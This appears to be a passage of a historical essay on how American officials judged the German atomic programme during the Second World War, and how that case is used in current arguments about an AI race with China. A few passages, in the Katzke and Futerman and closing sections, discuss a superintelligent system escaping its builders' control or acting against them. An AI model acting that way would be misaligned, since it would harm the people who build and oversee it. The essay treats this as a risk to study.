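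On 17 January 1944 Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, and agreed with the British conclusion that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he added that as long as there were definite possibilities to the contrary, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". The evidence was indirect and negative, and the reports that Germany had enough raw material and the early interest of its scientists still had to be explained away.

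Groves's staff had also just heard from Bohr, who reached the United States in December 1943 and told Furman about Heisenberg's visit to Copenhagen. Houghton does not report exactly what Bohr said, but assumes it matched Bohr's later drafts, in which Heisenberg gave the impression that Germany was doing everything to develop atomic weapons. If so, the testimony was alarming and came from an eminent witness, but it was more than two years out of date.

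American officials gradually changed how they talked about Germany. In February 1944 Stimson told a few leading members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". When he briefed some of them again in June, he used the German danger to justify what the project had already done, saying that the United States had been in a serious race early on and had probably started behind. Bush added that the Americans were probably well ahead by then, because Allied bombers had been hitting German industry.

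### Alsos

Groves and his security chief, John Lansdale, decided in 1943 that they could get reliable information only by sending investigators in behind the advancing armies. Boris Pash, an Army intelligence officer, commanded the mission, called Alsos (Greek for "grove"). It began in Italy in the winter of 1943–44. The Italian physicists knew almost nothing about the German work because the Germans had not confided in them, but Groves regarded the trip mainly as practice for France and Germany.

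Goudsmit became scientific chief in May 1944. He spoke several languages and knew many of the French and German physicists personally. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans captured him. His parents had stayed in the Netherlands, and the Germans had murdered them.

The evidence came in slowly, and some of it was worrying. In Rome in June, the physicist Gian Carlo Wick produced a letter in which Heisenberg wrote that his laboratory had moved to a "woody region" in southern Germany. Pash drove into Paris behind the first French tanks on 25 August and found Joliot-Curie, who believed that the Germans had made little progress. Goudsmit thought Joliot-Curie had no idea what was happening in Germany. In September a Belgian mining company told Pash that it had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since 1940, whereas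 German customers had bought less than a ton a month before the war. Popp and de Klerk give a much lower figure, 370 tonnes of oxide, but either amount was enough to worry Groves, who had told Dill that such reports needed an explanation.

Allied troops took Strasbourg in late November 1944. Goudsmit found letters and notes about the uranium project among the papers left there by von Weizsäcker, who had been a professor at the city's university. They described laboratory work towards a reactor, with no sign of factories. By then Goudsmit's team had also inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water. He called the German project "small-time stuff" and concluded that the Germans did not have an atomic bomb and would not be able to make one soon.

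Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, and Groves was not satisfied. In December American intelligence still sent an armed agent, the former baseball player Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg got the impression that Heisenberg was not building a bomb. On 13 March 1945 Gerard Kuiper, an astronomer with Alsos, wrote to a colleague that it would be wiser to worry about the chance of losing the war "if certain high explosives are developed in time". The letter appears in the Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a collection that supports the idea of a larger secret German programme. It suggests that at least one member of the mission was still afraid, but Kuiper did not mention uranium, and the letter is not evidence of such a programme. Groves was convinced that spring, when Alsos captured the German uranium, the last pile and the scientists.

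### Why finding nothing did not settle the matter

The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose that Groves began with a 20% chance that Germany had a serious bomb programme, and that his agents had an 80% chance of noticing one if it existed. If they found nothing, the chance would fall to about 5%. But if the agents would have noticed a real programme only 20% of the time, finding nothing would reduce the chance only to about 17%. (These numbers are invented.)

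Many of the Americans' fears gave them reason to think a search would miss a German programme. Oppenheimer told Furman that the Germans might find a way to separate uranium in a "kitchen sink", meaning a method so simple that it needed no giant factory. Groves thought their best prospect was plutonium, which required a smaller industrial effort, especially if the Germans used prisoners and ignored the prisoners' safety. The suspicion that German journals were a trick also meant that even reassuring papers did not count as evidence of safety.

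None of this was irrational in 1942, but by 1944 the Americans knew from their own factories how hard a bomb was to build. A German bomb had looked credible when the British thought one could be built fairly cheaply, but much less so once the Americans had hired over 100,000 people and tried every method they could think of without finding a short cut. A hidden German programme would have needed a discovery that the whole Manhattan Project had missed. Groves was right that this could not be ruled out, but he was asking for proof that only the occupation of Germany could provide. He got that proof when the war in Europe was almost over, too late to affect the decision whether to build a bomb against Germany.

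### Why the work went on

The Strasbourg papers had no visible effect on the American programme. Popp and colleagues attribute this to the programme's "immense" momentum, as does Makhijani, but the word "momentum" covers several different motives.

One reason was that finishing the bombs would cost much less than starting had. By the end of 1944, the United States had built the factories and spent most of the project's nearly two billion dollars. Anyone who saw any use for an atomic bomb could now have one for comparatively little more money.

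Officials also feared having nothing to show for the expense. After the War Department refused to let Senator Harry Truman investigate the project, he wrote to Stimson in March 1944 that the department would be responsible for any waste. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded but would investigate nothing else if it failed. James Byrnes, who ran Roosevelt's Office of War Mobilization, warned the president in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Truman became president in April and soon chose Byrnes to represent him on the committee that considered how to use the bomb.

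The war with Japan gave the United States a military reason to continue. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, Groves began by writing that the bomb should help to win "the present war more quickly with a saving in American lives and treasure", and that the United States would be safer afterwards if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Germany was then about two weeks from surrender. The argument about postwar safety did not depend on any particular enemy, and the Military Policy Committee had made a similar one in December 1942.

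### How early Japan became the target

In the same memorandum Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", a claim Makhijani takes seriously. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee favoured the fleet at Truk as the target. One general had suggested Tokyo, and nobody at the meeting seems to have proposed a German target. Later that year the project chose the American B-29 to carry the bomb. Hewlett and Anderson infer that Japan was already the target, because nobody intended the B-29 for use in Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and the summary of their meeting does not mention using it on Germany. Makhijani also found no plans for attacking Germany with the bomb, although in August 1943 the committee had thought one might be ready by the autumn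 of 1944 or January 1945.

"Always" is still too strong. In June 1943, seven weeks after the discussion of Truk, Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme "would shift if we had in mind use against Japan". He is unlikely to have said this if Japan had already been the settled target. The choice of aircraft is also weak evidence, because General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, insisted on an American plane even though the British Lancaster could have carried the bomb. In December 1944 Roosevelt asked Groves about using the bomb on Germany. The evidence fits an early preference for Japan better than a firm decision.

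Most of the scientists knew nothing of this preference. Bethe told Makhijani in 1995 that he was "amazed" by the record of the 1943 meeting, because he had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, had thought the same.

The change of target altered the bomb's purpose. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb to deter a country that might have one too. Japan had no bomb to deter, and the Americans were now preparing to use theirs first. Scientists such as Szilard who pressed for the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945 may therefore have been consistent.

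### Rotblat's departure

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. He was the only scientist there to leave the project after it became clear that Germany was not a nuclear threat. He wrote in 1985 that once he knew this, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". The authorities did not let him discuss his decision with his colleagues.

Historians have wondered whether this was his only motive, and his biographer Andrew Brown considers other factors. Rotblat had been separated from his wife since 1939, when she was trapped in Poland, and he hoped to find out what had happened to her. Security officers also suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, which he denied. Officially, he left out of concern for his family, a reason he later said he had agreed to give to avoid a fuss. He may well have had both reasons, but the evidence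 for the moral one is largely his own account, published forty years later.

He thought the most common reason the others stayed was "simple curiosity" about whether the calculations would prove correct, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Groves's secrecy made this easier, because it kept them from learning what intelligence existed about Germany or how officials planned to use the bomb.

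### What the Germans knew

The German physicists knew little about what the Americans were doing. According to *Bomb Apologetics*, a Physics Today article on Farm Hall, they believed they were far ahead of the Allies. They expected the Allies to be eager for their reactor research after the war. Evidence from Farm Hall and Alsos, discussed in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), suggests that they never seriously checked whether they were ahead.

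The German scientists received scraps of information. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that a contact in Switzerland had kept him informed about uranium research there and had once reported that the Americans had built a heavy-water plant. The Manhattan Project did build several, but as a sideline. Heisenberg, whose reactor depended on heavy water, may have taken the report to mean that the Americans were following the same route some way behind. Gerlach, who ran the uranium project from 1944, called the intelligence he received "absurd".

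Heisenberg told the others at Farm Hall that in the summer of 1944 an official had asked him about an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden unless Germany surrendered. In one version he had replied "No", and in another that it was "absolutely possible". Twenty years later he added that the threat had come from Lisbon, had given Germany six weeks to ask for peace, and had reached him through an aide of Göring's. By then he recalled answering that an American bomb was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

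There is no evidence of a real threat, and the Americans were still a year from having a bomb. The rumour may have been a garbled version of a message from Groves. In June 1944 he sent false information to Germany through German agents whom the Americans had caught after they travelled through Portugal. He acknowledged that American scientists were working on atomic energy, but described a small academic effort and named people who had nothing to do with the real project. The timing and the Portuguese connection fit, though Lisbon was full of spies and nobody has traced the rumour. That August a German physics magazine reprinted a Swedish newspaper report that Americans were developing a uranium bomb. No physicist could have believed the report's claim that five kilograms would blow a hole a kilometre deep and 40 kilometres in radius.

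In early 1945 German intelligence sent better questions to an agent in the United States, without knowing that the Federal Bureau of Investigation controlled the agent's radio. The bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, passed them to the White House on 9 February. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water, how they protected laboratory staff from neutrons, and what they coated uranium rods with. The Germans did not ask about enrichment or about graphite, which the Americans were already using in large reactors at Hanford. Wellerstein concludes that whoever wrote the questions wanted help building a reactor and knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project.

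### Flerov and the silence of the journals

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov concluded from a lack of publications that the United States must have a secret nuclear programme. In 1940 he had published the discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. He looked for American responses and found none, and he noticed that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

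The Germans could see the same gap in the journals. Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since early 1940, and in 1964 he recalled that he and his colleagues had taken the silence as a sign of secret research. But they did not think anyone could finish a bomb during the war, so the silence did not alarm them. Flerov thought the Americans could achieve more than the Germans believed possible.

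Flerov had taken silence in the American journals as a sign of a bomb project. By the same reasoning, the steady flow of papers from Germany suggested that there was no bomb project there. According to Popp and colleagues, Soviet scientists drew this conclusion from the book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg edited in 1943. Unlike the Germans, they also had help from Soviet spies, who were reporting on the British and American work. But the book was an ordinary publication, and the Americans could have drawn the same conclusion from it a year before they reached Strasbourg.

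## How the case is used in arguments about AI

In the 2020s, writers and officials began to cite the Manhattan Project in arguments about how fast the United States should develop AI. They focus mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work, and on superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The rival is usually China. Belfield, who argued that the United States had raced against nobody, wanted the history to be a warning. People who call for a new Manhattan Project tend to cite the American success without mentioning Germany.

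### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew on this history to predict that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected officials to react as they had to the bomb. They had been slow to heed Szilard, made Fermi wait months for $6,000 and ignored the British report before starting a full-scale effort in December 1941.

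That date is too early. Roosevelt approved pilot plants in June 1942 and the full programme that December. But Aschenbrenner is right that the government did little for two years and then moved quickly. More importantly, his account leaves out Germany. He thought it likely that China would have noticed AGI's importance and "launched a formidable AGI effort", much as Conant assumed in 1942 that the Germans had kept working at full speed.

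Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but he also argued that a government project was the only sensible choice. In his view, start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He feared that competing companies would neglect safety, whereas a country with a clear lead could use some of that lead to solve safety problems.

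The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved the report. They wanted Congress to allow multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies a high priority rating.

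According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. This judgement covered a range of technologies and does not show that China had a crash programme for AGI. The commission's executive summary lists AI among the industries that China subsidises, along with batteries, aviation and robotics. Such subsidies are evidence of ambition, as the German Army's funding of uranium research was, but a crash programme would require much more.

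The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI production, from chips to finished models. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relies on a CNBC report, says the commission still found a significant gap in computing power, due mainly to American export restrictions.

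President Donald Trump made the best-known official comparison in an executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order describes the United States as in a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to work on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

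The Genesis Mission order names no rival and provides no money, and its main tasks depend on what Congress appropriates. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo programme. Here "Manhattan Project" means little more than a large national effort in science.

### The Manhattan Trap

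*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence by accepting the assumptions of people who want one. The two assumptions are that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what is at stake. For the advantage to be decisive, the system would have to improve military power very suddenly and make it possible to defeat a nuclear-armed country.

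If all this is true, they argue, a race is dangerous at every stage. China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the threat, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could try to hide its project, but so much construction and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but in such a close race neither country could spare time for safety.

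The builders could also lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies would by definition be catastrophic if it escaped control. A decisive lead would require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even an AI system that obeyed its operators would give a few people overwhelming power within their own country. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

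Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back then earns 10*q* points on average, and racing earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Holding back is therefore better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine, or about 11%.

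The threshold is low because winning alone is worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each would do better to race no matter what the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The three dangers are meant to show that winning is worth much less than it seems. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely would give winning a higher value and reach the opposite conclusion.

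Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples depends on what one country believes about the other. Suppose that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. If the real chance of a Chinese project were 5% and the United States knew this, it would hold back, so its overestimate would have caused the race. Katzke and Futerman do not discuss the German uranium project, but the United States made the same kind of error about it.

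They think that inspectors and satellites could check an agreement on superintelligence because building it would require enormous data centres. They also think that inspections need not be perfect, since neither country would want to cheat if it trusted the other. They concede that checking would be harder if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites or needed much less computing power. Their argument also does not apply to people who expect AI to strengthen a country gradually. Such people can want an American lead without believing in a decisive moment.

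### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

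A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

In an example with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because the small gain in the chance of winning is not worth the extra risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half its capability. A wins with a safety of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, A knows that B could abandon safety and score 1.2. A therefore sets its safety at only 0.3, the size of its lead, and the risk rises to 70%.

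Public knowledge of capabilities can also make a race safer. If A had 1.8 and B had 0.5, A would know it was far enough ahead to take no risk. If each team knew only its own capability, A would still accept a 10% risk. The table uses the model's formulas to average over all possible capabilities of two teams.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
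| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and in every column the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing. In the last column, where skill counts for little and enmity is moderate, the danger is lower when every team knows everything than when each knows only about itself. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the first column rises to 60%.

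These results need not conflict with the advice that a country should find out whether it is really in a race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing, so their model covers only knowledge of a rival's position. In 1942 the Americans most needed to know whether Germany intended to build a bomb. Had they learned that Germany was not building bomb factories, they would have known that they were the only team, and a team on its own has nothing to gain by giving up safety.

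In practice it is hard to learn about a rival's intentions and its progress separately. The best way to find out whether Germany meant to build a bomb was to look for its factories, which would also have shown how far it had got. The model also leaves out mistaken beliefs. A team that wrongly thinks a rival is just behind it will choose as low a level of safety as it would in a close race, even if the rival does not exist.

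The formula for public knowledge supports one of Aschenbrenner's points, because a leader that knows it is well ahead has time to be careful. It gives less support to a sprint that provokes the other side to speed up, since this could shrink the lead and increase enmity.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project also had a possible catastrophe to check for. In the summer of 1942, a group led by Oppenheimer and Teller was studying whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusing hydrogen nuclei. Teller noticed that the heat might also fuse nuclei in the air or the sea, starting a reaction that might spread around the world.

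Oppenheimer reported the problem to Arthur Compton. Ord recounts that Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman trace the remark to a 1959 magazine article, so hindsight may have shaped it. If Compton did think this in 1942, he was unwilling to take that risk to beat Germany, even in the same summer that he warned Bush about German bombs.

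New calculations quickly convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists already knew this when Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the first test, in July 1945, would wipe out life on Earth.

The best-known written version of the argument is *Ignition of the atmosphere with nuclear bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates it to April 1946, after the test. The report explains the physics but does not show how much of the argument the physicists had worked out before July 1945.

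The three men compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. A reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed far more fusion than was likely. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature, although at the highest temperatures it was less than three times as large.

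They also calculated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to reach those temperatures. That would require completely fissioning over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the bombs dropped on Japan each split about a kilogram. In a larger fireball, light would carry off still more energy as it scattered from hot electrons, a process called inverse Compton scattering. Even so, they called for further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor.

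Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticizes how they checked it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and their wish for their country to have the bomb could have biased them. He compares the case with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, in which the Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion equal to five million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction.

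The wartime bombs were so far from heating enough air that a threefold error in their size would not have mattered. An overlooked reaction, like the one in 1954, was the more serious possibility. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second team to study the question independently and another to argue against the test. This would have needed only a few physicists, and Ord gives no indication that they lacked the time.

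The German evidence is much thinner. Speer recalled asking Heisenberg whether scientists could control a chain reaction with absolute certainty or whether it might continue, and wrote that Heisenberg had not given "any final answer". According to Speer, Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the world on fire.

Ord takes Speer's account to mean that German scientists had also considered whether a bomb could destroy humanity. The account shows only that Speer asked a question and remembered an unsatisfactory reply. He mentions no calculation, and he was asking about runaway fission, whereas Teller was worried about fusion in the air. Heisenberg could have reassured Speer, since Heisenberg knew that natural uranium needs a moderator to sustain a chain reaction and wrongly believed that a reactor would stabilise its own temperature. Perhaps Heisenberg was unusually cautious,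 or perhaps Speer misunderstood or misremembered him.

### How far the comparison holds

Ord warned in 2022 against expecting AI to repeat the history of the bomb, because the world was not on the brink of total war, AI was not itself a weapon, and companies might do much of the work that governments had done in the 1940s. He hoped these differences would prevent a similar arms race. He also noted that the bomb project had depended so much on chance and a few individuals that it might have turned out differently a second time. Companies do lead the work on AI, but his hope of avoiding an arms race looks weaker now that an American president has declared one.

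In 1942 the Americans had no German bomb research to examine. Today several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and test the models.

In a November report written jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the United States can no longer assume that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, rated Zhipu's model the most capable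 in cybersecurity of any model with published weights.

Five months is not much less than six. The committees' stronger point is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so even an older capability can do harm once it is freely available. They also describe a large competition for customers, in which Chinese companies take heavy losses, partly with state support, to win foreign users.

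Unlike Germany in the race for the bomb, China is thus a real competitor in AI. Tests of its models show its position but are little evidence of its intent, because a company can stay a few months behind the leaders by copying them, without any national plan to reach superintelligence first. The committees themselves write that the United States is "racing to build" superintelligence while China uses "stolen intelligence" to catch up. This describes China as a follower, though it might try to overtake the United States if it got the chance.

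Public tests also miss some models, because developers do not release them all. The committees mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced systems. If it did, outsiders would know less about its progress and might suspect the worst, as Flerov did when American physicists stopped publishing.

Openness also helps rivals, so a country that races to get ahead may speed up the one behind. Ord argues that one of the most important atomic secrets was that a bomb could be built. A government that paid for a bomb programme risked losing its whole investment if the task proved impossible or too expensive. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. Competitors who see an impressive AI model likewise learn that a similar investment will probably succeed. They can also use the model directly. The House committees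 accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them.

Proof that China was far behind would not end the race among AI companies, because they also compete with one another for customers and investors. In 1944, by contrast, the US government could have stopped the whole Manhattan Project with one decision. Aschenbrenner's proposed merger would reduce the number of teams, and Ord thinks that mergers like the British and American one could help in other technological races. Katzke and Futerman warn that a single project would be easier to attack and would give more power to the few people who controlled it.

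The winner of an AI race may also be in danger from its own invention, because a superintelligent system might act against its makers. An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, and apart from the fear that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the Americans of 1942 had little reason to think that building one first could destroy them. The Los Alamos physicists could assess that risk by comparing the rates at which a reaction in the air would produce and lose energy. AI researchers have no such calculation for loss of control, and experts disagree about how hard it would be to prevent.

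This makes it harder to say which choice is cautious. Ord writes that in 1939 Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would work and take precautions. Ord has heard a similar misunderstanding between AI researchers, who consider it conservative to expect slow progress, and safety experts, who consider it conservative to prepare for fast progress. The same difficulty arises with a foreign rival. Groves thought it safest to assume that Germany was working at full speed. A government that assumes the same about China protects itself against losing the race, but if it hurries as a result, it has less time to make its own AI safe.
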